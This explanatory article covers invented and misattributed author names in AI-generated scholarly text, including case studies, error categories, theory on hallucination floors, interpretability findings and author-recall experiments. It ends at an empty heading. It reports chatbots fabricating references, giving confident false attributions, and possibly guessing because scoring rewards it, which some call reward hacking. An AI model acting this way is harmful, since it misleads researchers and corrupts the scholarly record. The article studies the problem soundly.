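# Invented authors and affiliations in AI-generated scholarly text

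## What counts as an invented author or affiliation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write text that looks like scholarship, complete with authors, institutions and references. Some of these people and institutions do not exist, and others are real but had nothing to do with the work credited to them. Such names have appeared in conference proceedings, open repositories and popular science websites. A research literature on them has grown since 2023, with much more of it about authors than affiliations.

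Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 for prominent papers on fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by running a program repeatedly on generated and often malformed inputs. One of the answers was QSYM, a real paper from the 2018 USENIX Security Symposium. ChatGPT gave the correct title, venue and year, but it listed the authors as Sang Kil Yun, Junghwan R. Kim, Kwangkeun Lee, Maverick Woo and Il Paek. The publisher's record of *QSYM* (2018) lists Insu Yun, Sangho Lee, Meng Xu, Yeongjin Jang and Taesoo Kim.

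The false list has the right number of names, and three of its surnames (Yun, Kim and Lee) are correct, but each is paired with the wrong given name. "Sang Kil" is the given name of Sang Kil Cha, who did not write QSYM but co-wrote a survey of the field with Manès, Han and colleagues, *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018). Maverick Woo is a real researcher in the field who also co-wrote that survey, but not QSYM. Il Paek matches nobody on the true list, and Meng Xu and Yeongjin Jang are missing. A reader who knew the field slightly would probably not notice these errors.

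### How a language model comes to write a name

A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. When it answers a question, it assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. The software adds one of the likelier fragments to the text, and the process repeats. Benning (2023) describes the result as a mimicry of writers that combines words which tend to occur together, and can therefore produce statements that are statistically probable but factually wrong.

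Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that general-purpose chatbots compose plausible references from patterns in their training data instead of looking them up. If a paper's author list appeared often enough in that data, the most likely continuation will usually be correct. Otherwise, the most likely continuation after the title of a fuzzing paper tends to be a name associated with other fuzzing papers. The QSYM list fits this account well, though one output cannot prove how it arose. A chatbot with a search tool can do better by copying names from a page it has retrieved. A closed-book answer is one that relies on training alone.

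### The quarrel over "hallucination"

Output that reads as fact but is false or has no source is usually called *hallucination*, a term many people dislike. Robin Emsley, who edits the journal *Schizophrenia*, made one of the better-known complaints about it after trying ChatGPT as a research assistant. ChatGPT had suggested the thalamus as a brain region of interest for a study of antipsychotic drugs, and Emsley asked for supporting literature. It returned five references. One was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus. Emsley could trace only one of the other four, and the identifiers supplied with them led to unrelated publications. When told to check one of the false references, ChatGPT returned an apology and a "correct" reference that was also wrong, and a third attempt was no better.

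Emsley (2023) argues in *ChatGPT* that the chatbot supplied fabrications and falsifications rather than hallucinations, which are false perceptions. The US Office of Research Integrity defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating, changing or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research. If we stretch these definitions from data to references, an invented researcher looks like a fabrication and the scrambled QSYM list like a falsification. But both terms come from the vocabulary of misconduct, and Emsley concedes that *confabulation* would be the better description for anyone who assumes no malicious intent.

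Most critics of the word "hallucination" favor "confabulation", which in psychology means producing false memories without knowing that they are false or intending to deceive. Benning prefers it, and Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, argues that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception. In an exchange of letters reported in AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really 'hallucinate'?*, Thornton described citing non-existent references as a textbook confabulation. Brender agreed that "hallucination" should go but replied that a word about false memory has unwanted associations of its own. The United Nations University (UNU) has a more political objection, that talk of hallucinating machines shifts blame from the companies that build them to the software.

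Much of this disagreement disappears when a model's output is judged separately from the conduct of the person who uses it. A model cannot commit misconduct, but a researcher who pastes an unchecked reference into a manuscript perhaps can, and some writers defend the harsher words for that case. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) treats the unverified insertion of references to non-existent works as citation fabrication, indistinguishable from the falsification that two large engineering and computing societies, the IEEE and the ACM, already recognise as misconduct. Stringhini and Blackburn take the same view, regardless of why the reference was included. The board of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, was milder when such references turned up in its own 2025 papers. It pointed out that authors may simply have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked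 for a formatted reference, as Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. An author who did that had a real source in mind, which is very different from inventing evidence.

Nearly everyone still uses the term "hallucination" when counting these errors, and its breadth causes more trouble in practice than its psychological connotations. Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, applies it to references whose source does not exist or does not support the claim. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, count only works that do not exist and author lists that differ substantially from the real ones. A rate measured under the first definition is therefore a poor guide to the rate under the second.

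### Where names occur

Scholarly text has names in several places, and an invented name is a different error in each. The byline states who wrote the work, the affiliation line gives each author's employer, and the reference list credits earlier works to their authors. Acknowledgements thank colleagues, technicians and funders. Science news and popular websites also quote experts, usually with a title and an institution. For example, a formerly genuine Spanish-language site about volcanoes now introduces a team led by a "Dr. Elena Vasquez" and a "Dr. Marcus Chen". In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) could not match either name to a real volcanologist.

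Reference lists have received most of the attention because they are easy to check. A program can look up each entry's title and compare the listed authors with the record. But entries normally don't include affiliations, so an audit can cover millions of author names and reveal nothing about institutions. This is the main reason there is much less evidence on invented affiliations than on invented authors.

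### Four kinds of error

An *invented author* is a named researcher for whom a search finds no matching real person. For example, Brzozowski and Chung found "Elara Voss" listed as the sole author of a paper at a conference in North Macedonia, and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, has an author page for that name. OpenAI's GPT models use this name unusually often when asked for a fictional expert. Such names are *default names*, which some papers call "ghost names". A real person who only shares the name is not a match. Brzozowski and Chung stress that real people called Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen exist, and claim only that they found nobody of that name active in the stated field at the stated institution.

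A *misattributed author* is a real researcher credited with a work they did not write. The work itself may be imaginary. In November 2025, a pharmaceutical journal published an article that cited a 2019 piece in *Nature* by Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of the news site Retraction Watch. No such piece exists, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025), and the same reference list credited other non-existent articles to the research-integrity investigator Elisabeth Bik and to John Ioannidis of Stanford. In other cases, the work is real. One NeurIPS paper credits DeepFM, a method for predicting clicks on advertisements, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, who work for a company that sells detection software, traced the reference's title to one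 real paper and its authors and date to another.

A *corrupted author list* is the author list of a real work with names added, dropped or altered. The same NeurIPS collection has a reference to MuSR, a test of reasoning in language models, that omits two authors and adds one who had no part in it. Goldman describes smaller changes, in which a model expanded an author's initials into a guessed first name. In another of Stringhini and Blackburn's trials, Claude Opus 4.5 replaced all three authors on a real paper about malicious web links with seven other people.

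An *invented affiliation* is an institution that does not exist, or a false link between a person and a real institution. A second paper by "Elara Voss", in a journal that charges authors and checks little, falsely gives her a position at the Max Planck Society, a real German research organisation.

These categories overlap because two of them apply to a single name and one applies to a whole list. QSYM's false list is a corrupted author list. It contains one misattributed author, Woo, and at least one apparent composite, "Sang Kil Yun", who may count as an invented author if no researcher of that name is found. A study that counts bad references will score this list as one error, but one that counts bad names may score it as five. Other schemes use different categories. *CiteAudit* (2026), for instance, separates added, deleted and altered names from wholly invented lists.

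### What falls outside

Reference lists contained mistakes long before chatbots. People misspell names, copy the wrong year, or cite a preprint with the journal's details. Databases add errors when they misread a PDF or merge two versions of a paper. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checking service, which flagged seven as particularly suspicious. All seven were real works with defective records. A few listed the wrong first author, often because of how the database had formatted the name. These errors are not hallucinations, although a crude checking program would report them as such.

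The same caution applies to *unmatched references*, those for which a search of bibliographic databases finds no corresponding work. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, argues that language models are not the only source of references to nonexistent works. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of about 111 million references, accounts for the unmatched references that existed before the models came into use. An unmatched reference is therefore grounds for suspicion, but a rise in unmatched references above the level before language models is stronger evidence.

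Impersonation is a separate case. The psychologist Maryam Farhang found an article on her Google Scholar profile that carried her name and affiliation but that she had neither written nor approved (Retraction Watch, *Researcher ‘honestly shocked’ to discover name on paper, editor claims misunderstanding*, 2026). *False authorship* (Spinellis, 2025) describes an article on global business strategies, evidently written by a chatbot, that a dubious journal had published under Spinellis's name. At least two other supposed authors in that journal had been dead for several years. A model may write the text in such cases, but it almost certainly does not supply the names. Somebody chose well-placed professors to lend the journal credit, and in several cases gave false email addresses that made them hard to reach. In the case of the article that cited Oransky, by contrast, the last author said that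 two co-authors had used ChatGPT to check the references.

A model's invention is not always easy to separate from a person's deliberate fabrication. On Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records with false dates, listed as published in journals that do not exist. The most frequent author on these records is "Elena Vasquez". The name looks like a model's default, but the backdating and bulk upload look deliberate.

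A "ghost name" appears on the byline but belongs to no real person. It is easy to confuse with *ghost author*, an older term in publication ethics for someone who did much of the work on a paper, often for a company, but is not named on the byline.

### What identifiers and databases certify

People checking a name can look for a *persistent identifier*, a lasting code for a work, a person or an organisation. These identifiers help, but they prove less than their official appearance suggests.

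A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a code that identifies a work. A working DOI shows that somebody registered a record and that the code leads to it. It does not show that the named author wrote the work or that anyone reviewed it. The article falsely attributed to Spinellis had a valid DOI, and so do the 1,655 Zenodo records. A real DOI in a reference also doesn't show that the reference is real. In the article that cited Oransky, the DOI given for Ioannidis's supposed paper leads to a study of bone death in rabbits' hips.

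An ORCID iD distinguishes a researcher from others with the same name and links them to their own publications. Anyone in the research community can register with a given name, an email address and a password. ORCID does not collect passport or identity-card numbers, and it does not itself correct factual errors in entries, though it has a dispute procedure. An ORCID iD is therefore good evidence that someone controls an account but weak evidence of that person's identity.

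The Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list built to identify affiliations in scholarly records, gives each organisation it lists a ROR ID. A listing means that the registry has accepted the body as a research organisation, and ROR (2020) notes that it implies nothing about reputation or quality. Because a listing doesn't show who works at an organisation, checking for a ROR ID would catch an invented institute but not an invented person at a real one, such as "Elara Voss" at Max Planck.

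Most scholarly publishers register their DOIs through Crossref, whose records show what a publisher deposited, whether or not it is accurate. OpenAlex is a free catalogue that links works, authors and institutions using many other sources, and an entry shows only that one of those sources held a record. Semantic Scholar also gathers records from elsewhere and groups papers under author pages, but a page there does not prove that the person exists, as the one for "Elara Voss" shows. Tay warns that checking against such indexes loses its value if they take in fake papers.

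Absence from a database also proves little. Stringhini and Blackburn, whose checking program uses nine online sources, found that none of them covers all published papers. Technical reports are often missing from all nine, as are papers from certain publishers in law and the social sciences. Google Scholar has the widest coverage but blocks automated queries, so the program provides a Google Scholar link for a person to click for each suspect reference.

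## Why names are hard for a language model: theory and model internals

Language models seldom misspell a word, yet ChatGPT credited QSYM to the wrong five people. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur across millions of documents, so a model can apply them to sentences it has never seen. Author lists follow much weaker patterns. A paper's topic narrows the choice to people in the field, its year rules out those who had not begun publishing, and naming customs rule out most strings of letters. Many plausible lists remain, and no rule identifies the right one, so a model can give it reliably only if it has learned that list.

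Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts *arbitrary* and contrast them with systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example that resembles a citation. They asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university but the wrong year. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles and placed the degree at Harvard and MIT, respectively. All three invented titles would suit a researcher with Kalai's interests, because a model can learn what such dissertations tend to be about.

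### A floor under the error rate

If a model learns from a large random sample of statements about who wrote which paper, some papers will come up hundreds of times, some once, and many never. The model has no way to know who wrote the papers that never came up. Kalai and Vempala estimate how often it will encounter such a paper using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next statement concerns a new paper is roughly the share of statements in the sample that concern papers mentioned exactly once. If one statement in five concerns a paper that appears nowhere else in the sample, about one in five further statements will concern a paper the model has never seen.

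The argument also depends on *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. *Pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce calibrated models because it scores a model on the probability the model gave to the real text. If raising or lowering a whole group of probabilities would improve that score, training will usually make the change. A calibrated model therefore writes about unfamiliar papers roughly as often as its training text does. For each of these papers, it has to spread its probability over many plausible author lists, nearly all of them false.

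Kalai and Vempala proved their result for a model that writes freely, without a question to answer. Their framework has no separate test of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact is simply any statement that the source of the training text can produce. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to questions and to the answer "I don't know". They show that for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%:

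error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of statements in the training sample, and s, the *singleton rate*, is the share of them that concern something mentioned only once. E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model gives the answers it rates as fairly likely with how often those answers occur in the source of the training text.

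The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, that questions arrive with the same frequencies as in training, and that each answer has one written form. It also assumes that the correct answers are random and independent. Errors in the text or unusual questions would probably raise the error rate. Author lists fit the independence assumption only roughly, since people who have written together often do so again. A model can learn these patterns, which should make some of its guesses better than chance. But knowing who belongs to a research group isn't enough to identify which members wrote a given paper.

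### The bound in numbers

Suppose the training text contains 10 million statements about who wrote a paper, and 2 million of them concern papers mentioned only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. Even in a field of only a hundred researchers, there are 9,900 possible ordered pairs of authors for a two-author paper. E, the number of wrong answers, is therefore 9,899, and 2/E is 0.02 percentage points. The correction for sample size is 4.2 points. Subtracting both from the singleton rate shows that a perfectly calibrated model would give false authors at least 15.8% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method can keep the rate close to this minimum, at no more than 20.4% in this example.

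The size of the sample makes a large difference to what the theorem can guarantee:

| Statements in training | Correction for sample size (points) | Floor if the singleton rate is 20% | Floor if the singleton rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | none | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 8.2% | 38.2% |
| 10 million | 4.2 | 15.8% | 45.8% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.5% | 48.5% |

The missing floor in the first row is a limit of the proof, and does not mean that models do well on small collections.

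The singleton rate is a share of statements, which can differ greatly from the share of papers that appear only once. In the example, the other 8 million statements might cover only 800,000 papers. About 71% of the papers in the training text would then appear just once, although the singleton rate is 20%. The error rate weights each question by how often its paper comes up in the source text, so someone who asks mainly about little-known papers should expect a worse rate than the theorem's average.

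The floor drops by the amount of a model's miscalibration. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be very badly calibrated, because its output would look nothing like the training text. After pretraining, chatbots go through *post-training*, which teaches them to follow instructions and behave as assistants. OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration and found that it was good after pretraining and worse after post-training. The floor therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, and a finished chatbot can in principle get below it.

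Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on records that look a little like references. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They trained very simple models on sets of 10,000 records, varying how many appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%, and miscalibration also increased. They then trained four small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on synthetic biographies. Again, the models produced fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the rate of false statements by roughly 40% in one model but raised it in two others. These results support the direction of the theory, but they give little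 basis for predicting the error rate of a large commercial model.

### References are an awkward case

Kalai and Vempala did not think that their theorem explained invented references. They reasoned that people publish to be read, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training text, and the theorem's minimum hallucination rate for references should be low. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, repeat the point but acknowledge that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations.

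They suggest that the way the model stores information may be the cause. A network encodes everything it learns in a fixed set of numbers, and it stores publications less reliably than a database built from the same text. A more general theorem of theirs covers this case. Suppose we show a model an even mixture of true answers and random false ones, and count an answer as accepted if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model's error rate when writing answers itself will be at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task, with small corrections like those above. A model that misjudges 10% of author lists would write false ones at least about 20% of the time, whether it never saw the lists or saw them and stored them badly.

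The argument about repeated mentions is weaker for authors than for titles. Many citation styles shorten a long author list to "et al." and reduce given names to initials, so a paper's title may appear in full dozens of times while its complete author list appears on only a few pages. That would fit the QSYM answer, which had the correct title but garbled names. However, outsiders can't easily count mentions in a commercial model's training text. Rare mentions and poor storage probably both contribute to the errors.

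### Why a model guesses instead of abstaining

Neither cause explains why a finished chatbot doesn't say that it doesn't know a paper's authors. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an author list would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining, and guessing never lowers its score, however low its confidence. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

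They propose stating a penalty in the question itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t at 75%, a mistake loses three points, and the model that is 30% sure would expect to lose 1.8 points by guessing. Abstaining is better whenever confidence is below t.

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the value of a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They used 4,326 short factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's score, with Gemini's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55. All four models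 remained overconfident. Without the safeguard, each would have scored higher under penalties of three and nine points by never answering. The experiment shows that ordinary scoring discourages a useful safeguard, but it can't show that scoring caused the guessing because it did not change how any model was trained.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) replies that incentives affect only surface behavior. It argues that a transformer produces coherent continuations of text and has no internal access to truth, so a reliable system needs an outside source of truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. As a proof of principle, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". That database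 is arguably the kind of outside source that *Incentives or Ontology?* calls for. Both sides expect a model fresh from pretraining to make errors, but they disagree about how far better scoring could reduce them.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the incentive account directly on citations. The study put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, some taken right after pretraining and others from later stages of training. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third real but little-cited ones, and a third had no correct citation. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Explicitly asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in pretrained ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 points. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations rated the post-trained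 answers higher 86% of the time, mostly because they contained more citations.

That pattern fits the incentive account, but Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Instruction-following could explain the rest, since a model trained to follow instructions will supply references when asked, and a model that ignores the request has fewer chances to invent one. Testing which explanation is right would require training otherwise identical models under different rewards. For now, there is good evidence that post-training increases invented citations in these open models, but much weaker evidence that the way guesses are scored is the reason.

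### Features for known and unknown names

In the incentive argument, a model has some degree of confidence in its answer. Researchers have looked inside models for the source of that confidence. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break down a model's internal activity into *features*, many of which respond to something a person can recognise.

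They first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on only one of the two groups. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to names such as LeBron James and to the film *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and to "20 Angry Men". The most general of these features, which worked for all four types of entity, were in the middle layers of the network.

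To test whether these features affect behavior, the researchers changed their strength artificially and asked 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the small Gemma chatbot refuse almost every time, and removing it made refusals much rarer. The unmodified chatbot declined a question about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. The features probably act through components of the network that retrieve facts by drawing on the part of the text where the name occurs, since these components draw on it less when the "unknown" feature is strong. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

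A model can represent its ignorance internally without acting on it. When asked whether it was sure that it knew an entity, the small Gemma model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B, similarly finds that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will abstain. This gap also makes it possible to build detectors from a model's internal signals.

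### A researcher's name and a guessed paper

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers built a simplified copy of the model to trace how features influence one another, then tested their conclusions by altering features in the original.

When Claude worked as a plain text predictor and was given a sentence about the sport played by "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, it filled in pickleball. As an assistant, it apologized and said it could find no record of such a player. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group further. For Michael Jordan, features that mark a known entity or a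 known answer suppress it, and Claude replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated those "known" features for Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

They then asked Claude to name one paper by Josh Batson, a researcher on the team, and it replied that it could not confidently name one. When they asked the same about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. In the previous section's terms, Claude had made Karpathy a misattributed author.

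Batson's name activated none of the "known answer" features. Karpathy's name activated several, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's, and they inhibited the refusal. Once the model had started to answer, it picked a famous paper in Karpathy's field. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model refused to answer about Karpathy too. The error probably happened because recognizing a person's name can switch off the refusal even if the model doesn't know that person's papers. Somebody slightly famous may be at more risk of misattribution than somebody obscure, at least in a model that has learned to refuse when a name is unfamiliar.

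The evidence for these findings is limited. The models all date from 2024, and most are small. Ferrando and colleagues tested players, films, cities and songs, and worked only in English, according to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post on similar interventions in Arabic. The evidence on researchers comes from two names in one model. It also concerns what a person wrote, while most errors in reference lists concern who wrote a given paper. A familiar title might suppress refusal in the same way, but neither study tested that.

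Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they had to alter features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects. Under their account, activating the "unknown name" features should have made Claude refuse to answer about Michael Jordan, but it did not. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

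### What the theory predicts

Whether the cause is rare mention in the training data or poor storage in the model, models should invent authors more often for obscure papers. If rare mention is the main cause, errors should drop quickly once a paper has several mentions, whereas poor storage could cause errors even for papers with dozens. Citation counts are a rough public proxy for the number of mentions. Judging by the Karpathy case, wrong answers about obscure work should also tend to borrow famous names and titles from the same field.

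Permitting a model to abstain should also reduce invention, although permission alone may not be enough. The four commercial models in the 2026 experiment abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. But in Naboulsi's study, a line in the prompt that permitted abstention had almost no effect on open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters.

Search should help more. Kalai and Vempala's argument supports consulting a database even if it contains only the model's own training text, because a database keeps details that a network may lose. But when a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or say "I don't know", and scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" still favors a guess.

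## Experiments that ask models who wrote a paper

The most direct way to test whether a paper's obscurity leads to false names is to give a model the title of a real paper and ask who wrote it. A program can then score the answer against the author list on record. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked three models this question about 9,108 papers.

The researchers started from 10 million random records in the Open Academic Graph, a 2019 snapshot of the scholarly literature, and took current citation counts from Semantic Scholar. They dropped books, patents, titles not in English, papers with more than 20 authors, and records on which the two sources disagreed. That left 1.92 million papers. The median paper had seven citations, and only 178 had more than 4,096. To cover highly cited work as well, they divided the papers into 13 citation bands and drew up to 100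 from each band in each of eight fields: medicine, biology, chemistry, computer science, psychology, physics, materials science and mathematics.

Every question used the same wording to ask who wrote a paper, given its title and year of publication. The prompt asked for a comma-separated list of names with no other text, and gave six examples with between one and twelve authors. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered closed-book, without web search.

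### How the score works

A program compared each answer with the record and treated two names as the same if the surname and first initial matched. It then counted correct names, false names and missed authors, and calculated:

error rate = (false + missed) / (correct + false + missed)

The denominator is the number of distinct names across both lists. Suppose A, B, C and D wrote a paper, and the model answers A, B and X. Two names are correct, one is false (X) and two are missing (C and D). Three of the five distinct names are errors, so the error rate is 60%. Statisticians call this the Jaccard distance. Each false name and each missing author counts as one error. ChatGPT's list for QSYM would score 100%, because none of its three correct surnames has the right initial.

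Any name that is not in the record counts as false, even if a researcher of that name exists. The study therefore measures corrupted author lists but cannot show how many of the false names are invented and how many are misattributed.

### Obscure papers and famous ones

All three models had error rates above 98% on papers with at most two citations. On the most-cited papers, the rate was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows averages across the three models for some citation bands, with false and missed names counted separately.

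| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers | False names, as a share of names supplied | Missed authors, as a share of true authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| 9–16 | 12.0% | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| 33–64 | 10.7% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70.2% | 68.0% |
| 4,097 or more | 0.01% | 23.9% | 24.3% |

The last two columns are nearly equal in every row because the models put roughly one false name in place of each author they left out.

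Across the whole sample, the average error rate was 91% for GPT-4o, 87% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These averages understate the error rate for the literature as a whole, because the sample deliberately includes a much larger share of famous papers. Weighting each band by its share of the 1.92 million papers puts the proportion of false names at about 95%. But people ask about well-known papers more often than about randomly chosen ones, so neither the weighted nor the unweighted averages describe ordinary use.

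The link with citations held when the researchers controlled for field, year, title length and number of authors. Each doubling of a paper's citations reduced the odds of error by 34–36%. When nearly every answer is wrong, a reduction of that size barely changes the error rate; a 35% cut in the odds lowers it from 98% to 97%.

Materials science and chemistry had the highest error rates, and computer science and physics the lowest. GPT-4o's rate was 97% in materials science and 85% in physics. Longer author lists don't explain the difference, since medicine had the longest lists in the sample and a lower error rate than materials science. Zhong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that computer scientists post more of their work openly and discuss it more online, while more materials science is behind paywalls.

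Two other studies started from people rather than papers. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked three models to reconstruct scholars' coauthor lists, and found that the gap between highly cited and little-cited scholars varied by discipline and model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) scored 140 models on questions about 345 researchers. It found that citation counts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how often the models recognized someone, and attributed the rest to how often a specific fact appears in text, which citations only partly reflect.

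That qualification matters for deciding whether models give false names mainly because they rarely saw the paper mentioned in training or because they stored the names poorly. If rare mention were the main cause, errors should fall quickly as citations increase, yet 93% of names were still false for papers with 33–64 citations. This looks like poor storage, but a citation often gives only the first author, and the citing paper may not be in the training text.

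Zhong and colleagues checked the second possibility by searching two open collections of training text for titles together with the first author's name. The average number of matches rose with citations, which supports using citation counts as a proxy for how often a fact appears in training text. But in every band up to 4,096 citations, at least half the papers had no match. Exact searches also miss many real mentions. When the researchers capitalized every word of the titles, the average for the top band in the larger collection fell from 661 matches to 18. The slow decline in errors is therefore compatible with both explanations.

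### Later authors and padded lists

The models named first authors more reliably than later ones. Among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth author 71% of the time. Last authors, who in many fields lead the laboratory, had no advantage. The names the models supplied were also more often false further down the list. DeepSeek-R1's first name was false in 21% of these answers and its tenth in 57%. The use of "et al." in citations probably contributes to this pattern.

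The models also made short author lists too long. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were false, even though two of the six examples in the prompt showed that one name was an acceptable answer. The average for single-author papers was 3.1 names in medicine, where large teams are normal, and 2.1 in mathematics, where they are not. This fits the idea that a model learns what author lists usually look like in each field and produces a typical one.

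Padding can also make large teams seem easier to recall, because it raises error rates most for short author lists. Papers with more authors had slightly lower error rates, partly for this reason and partly because a longer answer has more chances to include a correct name. For papers with eleven or more authors, the models still supplied 10 names on average, of which 7 were false.

The researchers used a program that guesses ethnic origin from surnames to compare the models' false names with those in the literature. When they counted every occurrence of a name, the two closely matched. Chinese names made up 17.3% of the false names, compared with 16.2% of names in the 1.92 million papers. When they counted each distinct surname once, English, other Western and Japanese names were about 1.5 times as common among the false names as in the literature, and the ratio for Korean names was slightly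 higher. Russian names were only about 0.6 times as common. Surnames are a crude guide to origin, but these results show no sign that the models mostly fall back on a few English-sounding names when given a real title.

### Choosing the right list from four

A model that can't produce an author list may still recognize it. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same titles with four possible author lists each. One was correct, and the other three contained the same number of randomly chosen researchers from the same field. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the result expected from guessing and 100% means every choice was correct. GPT-4o scored 79% on papers with at most two citations, for which it had recalled almost no authors when asked directly. It scored 97% on papers with 65–128 citations.

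Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the false lists occur because the model fails to retrieve what it has learned, as when people recognize a name they could not recall. But a model could pick the true list over lists of randomly chosen researchers without having learned anything about the paper, because members of a real team often share a country, a language or a specialty.

Two harder versions of the test address this objection. In the first, each wrong list differed from the true one by a single researcher from the same field, and the score for the least-cited papers hardly changed, at 78%. In the second, the substitute was a real collaborator of the paper's first author. The score fell to 53%, meaning GPT-4o chose the correct list about 65% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

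Even the second version may be too easy for longer lists. Each wrong list is a copy of the true one with one name changed. If the three copies change different positions, every true name appears on at least three of the four lists, and a model could find the answer by choosing the list that the others most resemble. This shortcut doesn't work for papers with one or two authors, so separate results for those papers would be a better test. The experiment shows that GPT-4o has information that helps it tell a true list from a nearly correct one. It is unclear how much of that information concerns the paper itself and how much concerns who works on which topics.

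### A familiarity signal before the first name

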